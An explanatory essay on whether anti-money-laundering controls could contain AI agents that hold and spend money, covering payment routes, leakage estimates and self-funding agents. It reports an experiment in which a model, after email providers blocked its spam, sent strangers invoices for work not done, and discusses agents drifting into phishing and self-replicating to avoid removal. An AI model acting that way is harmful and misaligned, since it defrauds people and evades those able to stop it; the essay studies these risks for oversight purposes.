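# How AI agents differ from human money launderers, and what that means for financial controls

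## Money laundering, financial controls and AI agents that hold money

Money laundering is turning the proceeds of a crime into money that the offender can spend or invest with little risk. Governments try to stop it with anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, the laws and checks that make banks and other businesses identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 laid the foundation by requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations are now the global standard. These rules were written for human customers and companies with humans behind them. But since 2025, payment companies have begun enabling AI agents (software that plans and acts with little supervision) to hold and spend money. Controls built for people may not restrain such software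 to the same degree.

### A drug wholesaler's cash

Laundering starts from a predicate offence, the crime that produced the money. *Money Laundering* (Levi and Reuter, 2006), a long review of the research, describes the usual three stages. Placement gets the money into the financial system, layering puts distance between the money and the crime, and integration makes the money look like ordinary business income. Real cases may skip a stage or add others.

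Suppose a cocaine wholesaler in the United States has $300,000 in banknotes from his sales. He can spend some of it on restaurants and holidays, but most serious crime for profit brings in more than the offender can spend in cash in the short run. Keeping a large amount of cash also attracts the police and other criminals, so he wants the money in a bank.

Placement is the point at which he is most exposed, and investigators give it most of their attention. The bank begins with a know-your-customer (KYC) check: its staff verify who he is and where he lives, and ask whether the sum fits what they know of his income. If the answers do not satisfy them, they should refuse the account or the transaction. A cash deposit above $10,000 also triggers a report to the government, whether or not anybody finds it suspicious, and splitting a deposit to stay under that line is an offence in its own right.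 Perhaps this is why so much cash never goes near a local bank. In a set of Dutch court cases from 1990 to 2000 that Levi and Reuter cite, taking currency out of the country accounted for 31 of the 58 recorded forms of concealment. (Cases that reach a final appeal are hardly a fair sample, since a suitcase of money is easier to prove than a false set of accounts.)

Suppose he gets the money in anyway, through the account of a small trading company. Layering then consists of transfers between companies and accounts, some of them abroad. One control on layering is the beneficial-ownership check, in which the bank has to find out which human being ultimately owns or controls the company, because the name on the account may belong to a stand-in. Another is transaction monitoring, in which the bank compares the movements on the account with what it knows about the customer. Large transfers from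 four countries, for example, would be unusual for a furniture shop. When bank staff cannot explain such a pattern, they file a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is a small Treasury agency called FinCEN. Borders tend to help the wholesaler because they delay information more than money.

In the integration stage, the launderer buys a few flats and lives on the rent. Fewer people check on him at this stage. When Levi and Reuter wrote, American estate agents had no duty to examine their customers or report them.

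The remaining controls are enforcement measures. Freezing stops money from leaving an account while the authorities investigate. Confiscation permanently transfers it to the state, and the burden of proof often shifts to the owner once a court has convicted him. Prosecution can put him in prison for the drug offence, the laundering or both. Countries have differed in how directly a report leads to a freeze. In 2006, a report in Austria, Germany, Liechtenstein or Switzerland automatically froze the account for several days while a prosecutor decided whether to open a case. Australia, Canada and the United States instead collected vast amounts of financial data and searched it for suspicious behaviour, and the American agencies received more reports than they could use efficiently.

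Money laundering controls depend almost entirely on private firms. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, describes bankers, lawyers, accountants and car dealers as "unpaid agents of the state". Regulators enforce this role with penalties, which totaled $36 billion for financial institutions between 2008 and 2019.

### What counts as an AI agent that holds money

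The word "agent" covers a wide range of software. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes of a meeting held that June, records that no single agreed definition exists. The most usable one for present purposes comes from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce, which is buying and selling by AI agents. They define an autonomous financial agent as software that runs on one or more large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and meets four conditions:

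1. It maintains a persistent state that includes financial assets or a means of payment.
2. It plans and executes transactions independently.
3. It operates without a human approving each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems, such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

This excludes a chatbot that only gives financial advice, a trading tool that waits for a person to click "confirm", and the older kind of trading program that follows fixed rules. It includes a broad range of payment methods, including a cryptocurrency wallet, a prepaid account, or permission to use somebody else's card.

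Mao and colleagues also grade autonomy from 0 to 3. At level 2, the agent makes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and humans review them periodically. At level 3, humans set only the high-level goals and constraints. Most difficulties for AML controls arise at these two levels, because at the lower levels a person still makes the decisions or approves the exceptions.

### How agents pay in late 2026

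The most conventional way to give an agent access to money is to let it use a person's or company's card or account within limits. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Mercury, an American financial technology company, launched a payment card for agents in August. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International that agents can use under set permissions. The headlines overstate the novelty a little, because the customer is still a business. Davidovic and Tourpe's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that some providers give the agent a token that can charge a payment method its owner has already approved, without revealing the card details. The card network's AML filters, sanctions screening and limits on the pace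 of spending still apply.

The largest American banks are less open to third-party agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let these agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there, and that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase has gone further and blocks purchases by agents using card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The law is part of the problem, because most payment regimes require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, and there is no settled legal framework for delegating that authority to software.

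A second route is through agent payment protocols, which are shared technical standards for purchases by software. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, lists four. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised the agent's purchase. A protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines, such as for data or computing. The most widely used of the four is x402, which makes payment part of an ordinary web request. The software asks for a resource, the server replies with a price, and the software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary verifies the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain. Nearly all of this money moves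 in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a crypto token pegged to an ordinary currency, in this case the dollar.

Hodge counted about $52.7 million across 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents rather than simple scripts. Hodge concedes that the test may well undercount agents, because it treats a payer that keeps buying one service at one price as a script, and many agents may do that. It also leaves out whatever agents spend by card. Even so, agents have so far moved too little money in public view for anyone to measure how well AML controls work on them, so the evidence has to come mostly from human offenders.

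The third route is the self-custodied wallet. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the cryptocurrency in it, with no bank or exchange in between. OpenClaw, a free software framework for building agents, can give a language model direct control of such a key. In the European Union, a regulated crypto company that hosts a customer's wallet has KYC and AML duties equivalent to a bank's. A self-custodied wallet has no such company behind it, so nobody has to check the customer until the money reaches a regulated firm.

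### Who stands behind the agent

The same wallet or card can serve very different principals, and who the principal is probably matters more for financial controls than the payment method. It helps to separate three kinds of agent.

A criminal's agent moves money on a human offender's instructions. The wholesaler might use one to manage transfers between his companies. Levi and Reuter found some indications that offenders mostly launder their own money rather than hire a specialist, so such an agent would often replace the offender's own labour. There is still a predicate offence and a person the police can arrest.

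A delegated agent uses a lawful owner's account and may exceed what the owner allowed. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable discussed a shopper who sets a limit of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. If the agent buys it, a customer the bank has properly identified has paid for something he did not authorise, although no money has been laundered. The overspend could be much larger, for instance if an agent with a company card kept buying computing power for itself.

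An ownerless agent pays for its own operation and answers to no identifiable person. For example, a program could sell translations online, collect stablecoins in a self-custodied wallet, and spend them on the server it runs on and the language model it uses. Somebody owns that server, but no bank could name a beneficial owner of the agent. The autonomy scale above does not really cover this case, since even at level 3 humans set the goals. There is also less evidence for this kind of agent than for the others.

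An agent can move between these categories. A delegated agent with its own wallet becomes ownerless if its owner dies or loses interest, and a criminal's agent could keep running after the police arrest the criminal.

### Crime control and containment

AML controls exist to make crime less worthwhile and easier to trace. In Levi and Reuter's account, prevention should deter offenders from using banks and banks from serving them, while enforcement should punish those who launder money anyway. Levi says the original aims were to stop convicted criminals from keeping their gains and to discourage future crime, but he adds that the system's overall goal has never been clear. By any of these aims, the controls can succeed against the wholesaler without stopping any of his payments, because he may decide that the trade is no longer worth the trouble, or the records may help to convict him five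 years later.

Containing an agent is a different aim from convicting a person, and a control may help with one but not the other. Containment means keeping an agent from holding and spending enough money, for long enough, to keep itself running or grow. Records that help to convict somebody in five years do little to contain an agent if it has bought what it needed in the meantime. Freezing an agent's money can contain it even if nobody ever learns who set it up and no court convicts anyone.

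Governments have extended the system to a new purpose once before, when they relied on it heavily to fight the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Levi and Reuter thought it was an awkward fit, because the money may come from a lawful source and the state wants to prevent its use. The sums can also be tiny. They estimated that the direct costs of the Madrid bombing of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005 were not much more than $10,000 in total. They judged that the controls were unlikely to cut off terrorists' funds but might yield useful intelligence. Containing an agent looks closer to this problem than to the wholesaler's, because the concern is again what the money will buy.

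Financial controls have a poor record even against human money launderers. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review in the IMF's magazine, El Khoury (2026) concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering. Estimates of the share of criminal money that the authorities take range from well under 1% to about 2%. But these estimates are for human criminals. An agent may differ from the wholesaler in where its money comes from, what it must buy, how many copies of it can act at once and how long it can wait. It may also have no legal identity, no body and no fear of prison. Some of these differences could make agents harder to stop and others easier, so the controls could work better or worse against agents than against people.

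## What the leakage estimates measure

A leakage estimate is an estimate of how much criminal money gets past AML controls. Most published ones are interception rates, which divide the money that authorities seize or freeze by the amount that researchers think criminals launder. An interception rate of 0.2% does not mean that a human launderer has a 99.8% chance of getting through, so it cannot be used to infer that an AI agent would have a similar chance.

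### Two global estimates

The most widely cited figure, 0.2%, comes from Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Using mostly American government data, they found that authorities had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available. They pooled earlier studies of criminal income and concluded that $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of global GDP, was available for laundering in 2009. Dividing the seizures by this sum gives 0.19%, which they round up.

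The estimated range for the denominator is 2.1% to 4% of GDP, or roughly $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion. The interception rate rises to 0.26% with the low figure and falls to 0.13% with the high one, so it stays well below 1% across the quantified range of uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the $3.1 billion comes from only 38 of the 62 countries analysed, while the $1.6 trillion is for the whole world. For the true rate to reach 1%, worldwide seizures would have to total $16 billion, so the other countries would have to have seized about $13 billion, four times as much as the 38 combined. That seems unlikely because North America accounted for more than 80% of the recorded total. "Less than 1%" is therefore a much safer claim than "0.2%".

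North America's dominance also means that the global average describes hardly anybody's situation. If a quarter of the laundering took place there, which is about the region's share of world output, the interception rate would be roughly 0.6% in North America and 0.05% elsewhere.

Pietschmann and Walker sometimes describe the $1.6 trillion as money available for laundering through the financial system, and sometimes as money that criminals do launder. These amounts can differ, because an offender can also keep cash at home or spend it on the next shipment. If much of the available money never enters a bank, the rate for the money that does is higher than 0.2%.

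Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances even lower, at less than 0.1%. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year. The amount intercepted is almost the same as UNODC's, so nearly all of the difference comes from the denominator, which counts everything criminals earn. Pietschmann and Walker would have got 0.15% if they had divided by their own estimate of all criminal proceeds ($2.1 trillion). The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing about $3 billion by a few trillion gives a similar percentage whether or not the trillions are right.

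### Europe's 2%

The European figures are about ten times higher. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) reports a survey of the national offices that trace and recover criminal assets. Twenty-five of the 28 member states replied. Twenty-one offices gave figures for assets provisionally seized or frozen between 2010 and 2014, and only 15 gave figures for assets confiscated after a final court decision.

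Europol left out the highest and lowest figure in each year and averaged the rest, which came to €96.3 million per country, or 0.018% of the average GDP of the responding countries. Applying the same ratio to the whole EU gives €2.4 billion a year in seized or frozen assets. The corresponding estimate for confiscated assets is €1.2 billion. Europol divided both estimates by about €110 billion, which is what the research institute Transcrime estimated illicit markets in the EU generated in 2010. This gives 2.2% seized or frozen and 1.1% confiscated.

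Leaving out the highest figure matters a great deal. In every year of the survey, the highest figure from a single office was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. These top figures average €6.5 billion a year, which alone would be 6% of €110 billion. Perhaps the office or offices valued assets in an unusual way, since Europol warns that the criteria differ from country to country. Still, dropping the extremes is an odd way to find a total, even if it is a sensible way to find a typical country.

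The denominator matters about as much. Transcrime's €110 billion is 0.9% of the EU's GDP, whereas Pietschmann and Walker put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of GDP worldwide. If Europol had applied 3.6% to the EU, its estimate of proceeds would have been about €440 billion and the share seized or frozen about 0.5%. Transcrime counted only illicit markets, so neither figure is obviously wrong. But the European rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to more than 6%, depending on how a single outlier is treated and how criminal income is defined.

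People have since repeated "2%" so often that its meaning has shifted. Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* reports that in June 2020 the European Commission still distinguished between the two rates, with about 2% of criminal proceeds frozen and 1% confiscated. In 2023, Europol's financial crime centre compared seizures with the profits of nine criminal markets, which it put at €92 billion to €188 billion a year. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* reports that seizures were 4.4% of the lower estimate and 2.2% of the higher, which implies seizures of about €4.1 billion. The centre then argued that even €188 billion was surely too low and concluded that the rate remained below 2%, a figure that depended on its judgement of how much profit the estimates had missed.

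The most recent official figure comes from a January 2026 working paper by Cyprus, which then held the presidency of the EU Council. According to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, the paper put the income of organised crime in the EU at €139 billion a year or more and the confiscation rate below 2%. The 2% figure was originally the share provisionally frozen, but it is now used as an upper limit on the share confiscated. Academics have blurred the terms too. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering*, a generally careful assessment of the American system, cites Europol's 1.1% as the share of illegal activity that authorities detected. That figure includes only assets that courts have confiscated, and authorities detect far more than courts confiscate.

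### The risk of conviction

One older estimate concerns launderers' risk of conviction instead of the money they move. *Campaign Against Money Laundering Needs Boost, Experts Say* (Gomez, 2004) reports the findings of *Chasing Dirty Money*, a book by the economists Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman. The United States led the world in enforcement but brought only about 2,000 money laundering prosecutions a year and won fewer than 1,500 convictions. Since most experts agreed that criminals launder hundreds of billions of dollars a year, Reuter and Truman concluded that the risk was below 5%.

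To convert dollars laundered into a risk per person, we have to assume how much each launderer handles. With 1,500 convictions, a risk of 5% implies 30,000 launderers. If they laundered $300 billion in total, the average would be $10 million. But if the average were $1 million, there would be 300,000 launderers and the risk would be 0.5%. So "below 5%" is probably right, but it covers a very wide range.

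The 5% conviction risk also seems to be annual. Someone who launders money for ten years at that risk has about a 60% chance of avoiding conviction, not 95%, assuming the years are independent.

### Why are drug seizures so much higher?

Pietschmann and Walker compare their 0.2% figure with the seizure rates for drugs, which are more than 20% for the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% for its cocaine. They question whether launderers can be so much smarter than traffickers, and mostly blame governments that have signed the right treaties but not put them into practice.

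Comparing the share of criminal money seized with the share of drugs seized probably makes financial controls look less effective than they are. Cocaine sales came to an estimated $85 billion in 2009, and producing the drug cost about $1 billion. Traffickers can therefore replace lost cocaine for a small fraction of its retail price, although it costs them more once it has been shipped overseas. A launderer loses the full value of any money seized, so seizing 1% of the money could hurt offenders more than seizing 1% of the drugs.

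The cocaine figures also show how little a high interception rate can achieve. Traffickers lost over 40% of what they produced and still made a gross profit of $84 billion. Cocaine was intercepted at two hundred times the rate for money, but the trade still paid for itself, which is what containment should prevent an agent from doing.

### Objections to the interception rate

The most common complaint about leakage estimates is that their denominators are guesses. Europol warns that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers". Pietschmann and Walker concede that no method of estimating money laundering is a gold standard. Ferwerda's *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018) finds no reliable consensus in the literature.

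This is a good reason to ignore the decimal places, but the global denominator cannot be wrong by enough to make the rate high. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that about $53 billion was available for laundering from cocaine alone. Even if cocaine had been the world's only profitable crime, seizures of $3.1 billion would have been under 6% of that money. The rate could be high only if they had also greatly overestimated the cocaine trade, or if their data missed most of the world's seizures.

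Another complaint is that AML controls did not cause all of the seizures. Ferwerda tried to weigh the costs and benefits of the controls for an imaginary EU country of 10 million people, using statistics from real member states. Only Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia had usable figures for confiscation, at around €3 million a year each. Most of the convictions in those countries were for laundering the offender's own proceeds, so a court might have confiscated the money for the predicate offence anyway. Ferwerda therefore counted only the share of convictions for laundering somebody else's proceeds. After adjusting for population and prices, this came to about €474,000 a year. By this reasoning, the published interception rates overstate what the controls accomplish.

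The leakage estimates may also understate what AML controls achieve, because AML reports help to solve cases that nobody records as money laundering. Judge and Kashyap cite an American tax agency's figures for its criminal investigations over three years. In more than 83% of the cases it recommended for prosecution, a bank or other business had filed a report about the main suspect, and convictions in those cases led to $7.7 billion in seizures. That is about $2.6 billion a year for one agency, not much less than Pietschmann and Walker counted for 38 countries. In a US government survey of more than 5,000 staff at six agencies, 72% of respondents had used such reports in existing investigations.

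The tax agency's figures show that investigators find the reports useful, but not how much money they would have missed without them. American firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from 280,000 in 2002, and they also report large cash transactions. With so many reports, many suspects will have one on file even if investigators caught them in some other way.

The most serious objection to interception rates is that they leave out the crimes that the controls prevented. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deters crime very well would capture little money, because there would be little to capture, while a bad system could capture large sums and miss far more. Other statistics have the same defect. Ferwerda notes that a rise in suspicious transaction reports could mean more laundering, less laundering because banks have become better at spotting it, or no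 change. Ferwerda's final table puts the costs at about €44 million a year but lists five of the six benefits, including the reduction in crime, as "unknown".

Levi and Reuter looked for such effects and came away with little. Beyond anecdotes, they write, nobody knows how the controls have changed laundering methods, the price of laundering or offenders' willingness to commit crimes. What data they had weakly suggested that the controls had not suppressed much crime. (Their essay draws heavily on Reuter and Truman's book, so the two should not count as separate findings.)

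Pol responds that a policy should be judged by its outcomes. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), Pol defends the interception rate as an interim proxy for outcomes, while admitting that some of the data are poorly substantiated. By this measure, the authorities take a negligible share of criminal enterprises' money. Two years later, Pol added that the controls cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Ferwerda's figures give nearly the same ratio, about 93 to 1, but Ferwerda draws no such conclusion from them because the controls' other benefits are unknown.

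Pol has a point, because anyone could excuse a failing policy by claiming without evidence that it deters unseen crime. The controls also did not deter anyone from making the money in the denominators. If $1.6 trillion a year remains, the problem is still enormous, even if it might have been worse without the controls. But this argument is about whether AML controls are worth their cost, and the interception rate still does not measure how hard it is to get money through them.

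### Five different quantities

Much of the confusion comes from using one number for five things:

- The interception rate is money seized or frozen divided by money estimated to be laundered. Apart from the risk of conviction, every estimate above is a version of it.
- The refusal rate is the share of single attempts, such as account applications, that a control turns away. The best evidence comes from field experiments on company formation agents and banks.
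- Deterrence is the share of would-be launderers who never try because of the controls. Economists have modelled the launderer's choice, but Levi and Reuter's "unknown" still applies to the size of the effect.
- The cost imposed is what the controls take from launderers who do try, in fees, delays, effort and bad prices. It is separate from the cost to banks, which is the subject of Pol's $300 billion.
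- Containment, unlike the other four, concerns whether an agent can go on paying its way.

A bank could refuse 100% of criminals by turning everybody away, so a refusal rate for criminals means little without one for honest customers. Levi and Reuter mention married people, usually women, who could not open an account because the household bills were in their partner's name. A criminal who stops trying to use banks may also still commit crimes. Levi and Reuter remark that laundering penalties fall only on offenders who save, because an offender who immediately spends everything has not laundered any money.

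The cost that controls impose on launderers is easy to forget because those who pay it still get their money through. Suppose somebody pays an intermediary 10% to move $1 million and the authorities seize nothing. The interception rate is zero, but the launderer has lost $100,000. Whether that matters depends on the profit margin. A cocaine dealer might not care, but an agent that earns only 5% more than it spends could not afford the fee for long.

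### A hundred would-be launderers

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each wants to launder $100,000. The controls deter 50 of them from committing the crime, and banks refuse another 30. The remaining 20 bring $2 million into the financial system, and the authorities later seize $4,000 of it. The interception rate is 0.2%, even though the controls kept out 80 of the 100 people.

The table compares this case with three others. In each, the authorities seize the same 0.2% of the money that gets in. The last column divides the seizures by all the money undeterred offenders made, including money banks refused. This is closer to Pol's calculation.

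| Case | Deterred | Refused | Get in | Seized | Seized as a share of money laundered | Seized as a share of criminal proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 30 | 20 | $4,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Stricter banks | 50 | 45 | 5 | $1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| No deterrence | 0 | 60 | 40 | $8,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| No deterrence and no refusals | 0 | 0 | 100 | $20,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

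The interception rate is the same in every row, even though the number of people who get in ranges from 5 to 100. Dividing by criminal proceeds is worse, because the system that lets everybody in then scores best, and stricter banks make the controls look four times less effective.

The 50 and the 30 are invented. If the real numbers were 2 and 3, critics like Pol would be right about nearly everything. An interception rate of 0.2% is equally consistent with both pairs of numbers, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

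### What an agent's chances depend on

The published figures are of little help in estimating an agent's chances, though they do support the conclusion that the state rarely confiscates criminal money once it is inside the financial system. For an agent that already has a working account, confiscation is therefore probably a smaller risk than the amount of legislation would suggest.

An interception rate covers only money that has already entered the financial system. In the example, a launderer's chance of getting in is 20%, or 40% for those who apply. Neither figure is related to the 0.2% interception rate. The 20% also depends on deterrence, and what deters a drug wholesaler may not deter software. In the "no deterrence" row, banks reject applicants at the same rate as in the original example, but twice as many launderers get in. If undeterred agents replaced human launderers, the change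 would not show up in the interception rate.

The published rates also measure the share of money intercepted, while containment depends on how many agents are stopped. Suppose one launderer has $910,000 and nine others have $10,000 each. If the authorities seize everything from the nine, they intercept 9% of the money and stop 90% of the launderers. If they instead take $90,000 from the first, they still intercept 9% of the money, but all ten launderers can continue operating.

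Europol notes that courts often confiscate assets three to six years after the authorities first froze them. Since a freeze alone can contain an agent, the 2.2% that authorities seized or froze is more relevant here than the 1.1% that courts confiscated. Neither figure includes some effective measures. For example, a bank that closes an account and returns the balance has seized nothing, but the agent can no longer pay from that account.

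In fact, a very low interception rate could go together with strong containment. Imagine an agent that receives $100 a day and spends nearly all of it at once, so that its account usually contains about $4. Each day there is a 5% chance that the bank freezes the account. On average the bank then catches 20 cents of every $100 that passes through, which is an interception rate of 0.2%. But the chance that the account survives 30 days is only 21%. If the agent could not open another one, these controls would stop four agents in five within a month. (If it could easily open another, they might stop none.)

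To measure how well AML controls contain AI agents, researchers would need to know what share of the agents that try to obtain and spend money over a given period fail to cover their running costs because of the controls. They would have to specify how much money an agent needs, how long it has to keep going, and how many times it may try again after a refusal. They would also need a baseline, which is the share of agents that would fail without the controls. If 70% of agents ran out of money within a month under AML controls, and 50% would have run out without them because nobody bought what they were selling, then the controls contained 20% of the agents.

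None of the estimates above comes close to measuring an agent's chance of keeping access to money, and better accounting of seizures would not change that. Measuring it would require counting all attempts, including failed ones, and following each agent until it lost access to money or the test ended. A bank and its regulator could do this with AI agents that they control, much as researchers have sent test applications to company formation agents. Until then, researchers will have to estimate an agent's chances from evidence about refusals, freezes and costs, and consider which parts of that evidence depend on the launderer being human.

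## Where an agent's money comes from and what it must buy

The drug wholesaler's money is criminal from the moment he earns it. An AI agent's money need not be, which suggests that AML controls might have nothing to catch:

1. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of a predicate offence.
2. An agent can earn money without any offence, for example by selling translations.
3. So an agent that lives on such earnings launders nothing, however long it runs and however little anybody controls it.
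4. The only financial controls left are those that work without a crime, namely identity checks, sanctions screening and the contract terms of banks, platforms and suppliers.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because banks have to verify and monitor all their customers, most of whom are honest, and the translating agent would face the same checks as anyone else. But after the identity check, the bank would find little. The agent can show that it earns its money legitimately, and its many small incoming payments and outgoing server bill look like those of a small online business. If the bank reports the account anyway, investigators will find no predicate offence and courts will have no criminal proceeds to confiscate.

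This lawful-income gap exists only for some agents. It doesn't exist for a criminal's agent, which moves the same dirty money its owner would. A delegated agent that overspends on a company card uses lawful money, but the company can cancel the card. The gap is widest for an ownerless agent, because nobody else has both the power and a reason to stop it.

### An agent that steals

An agent might instead get its money through fraud. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to send strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices, and the agents' total revenue after 72 hours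 was zero.

If somebody had paid, the money would have looked like the proceeds of fraud, and every control that applies to the wholesaler would have been relevant. There would also have been a victim to complain to the bank, whereas people who buy drugs or translations rarely do. (Whether there is a predicate offence at all when no human being meant to defraud anybody is less clear. A bank can block a payment on suspicion without settling that.)

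AML controls are therefore a greater obstacle to the thief than to the translator. That makes sense for controlling crime, but it is a problem for containment, because the controls are weakest against an agent that breaks no law, even if nobody can switch it off.

An agent may also move from honest to dishonest ways of making money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, warn that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise its revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They expect safety training to make this less likely without ruling it out. Qwen moved from unwanted emails to false invoices in less than three days.

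### What the money is for

Human criminals consume much of what they earn. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that 92% of gross profits from wholesale cocaine were available for laundering in 2009, but only 46% of profits from retail sales, presumably because street dealers earn less and live on it, while wholesalers earn more than they can consume. A wholesaler wants to turn the rest into wealth he can enjoy safely for decades, which is why he buys flats. He needs the money to look respectable long after the crime.

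An agent has to cover its running costs but has no use for property such as a flat. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for AI agents, lists rented computing time, credits for using language models, and the labour of other specialised agents as typical purchases. A self-funding agent is therefore more like the street dealer than the wholesaler, since it spends most of its income straight away and leaves little for a court to confiscate. It can also manage without the integration stage, because a payment for computing time only has to go through once. If the supplier learns a month later that the money was stolen, the agent has already used what it bought.

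A street dealer buys his groceries with cash from shops that do not ask who he is. An AI agent buys from online companies that can close its account. Its purchases may therefore be easier to block, even though its money is harder to confiscate than a drug wholesaler's.

A successful agent might still save. *The Agent Economy* describes budgeting rules that keep a minimum reserve and reinvest any surplus. The authorities could freeze such a reserve if a regulated company held it. But the agent would have less reason than the wholesaler to move its savings into property or a respectable business, and a human launderer takes many of his risks when he does that.

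### The break-even condition

All this assumes that an agent can pay its own way. Qu and colleagues call an AI system that does so without ongoing human involvement a self-sovereign agent, and they describe four levels on the way there:

1. A tool-assisted agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. An economically self-sustained agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs on a particular host or account, so whoever shuts that down stops the agent regardless of its balance.
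3. A replication-persistent agent can rent new machines and start copies of itself there, and it survives if copies appear faster than others remove them.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also revise its own strategies and code when platforms or markets change.

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

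An agent must pay to run its language model (inference), usually for each call. It must also pay for other online services (tools), server and storage rental (cloud), and fees on cryptocurrency payments (transactions). It also loses money on failed attempts (retries).

Refused payments or an intermediary's fees could therefore push an agent below break-even without anybody seizing its money.

An agent can meet the condition on average and still run out of money. Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run and wins one contract a month worth $1,000. Its expected revenue is about $33 a day, so it meets the condition. But if it starts with $210, it runs out of money after a week unless the contract comes before then. Qu and colleagues therefore say that the agent needs reserves, which a new agent is the least likely to have.

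The first agents to break even might still have owners. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, because that gives someone a reason to build them. In that case a person benefits from the agent, so there is an answer when the bank asks, as it usually does, who ultimately owns the money.

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but acknowledge that agents do not yet reliably meet the condition. Their most encouraging example is an agent that, according to its developer, published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. But they also note that small errors accumulate over long tasks, that agents often get worse when they modify themselves, and that hardly any benchmarks measure revenue and cost together. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test of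 real freelance projects, on which the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

### What agents have earned so far

The 2.5% figure, from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), is out of date. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Human judges compare each piece of work with what a paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

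These scores allow a rough test of the break-even condition. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives an average project price of $632.60. If an agent's chance of success does not depend on the price, Fable 5 would earn an average of about $100 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $53. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and Opus 4.8 up to $50. If both always spent the full budget, Fable 5 would lose money and Opus 4.8 would roughly break even.

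That is much closer than one would expect from the failure rates, but the calculation favours the agents. Half the projects are worth $200 or less, and if the agents succeed mostly on cheap ones, their income falls well below these figures. Agents in the benchmark also do not have to find clients or outbid anyone, and projects that require direct contact with the client are excluded. However, an agent in business could stick to the kinds of work it does well, and Qu and colleagues note that being profitable in one narrow field would be enough. But the agent would have to recognise which of its work is good, which seems to be difficult. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system judge the deliverables, the system accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's as the human judges did.

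Newer models are stronger, and they are cheap to run compared with human labour. Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the cost of OpenAI's September model at under $6 an hour for engineering work. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index took 28.9 hours on average, at a rate that works out at about $22 an hour. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work*, reports that both of those newer models and four others fell short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

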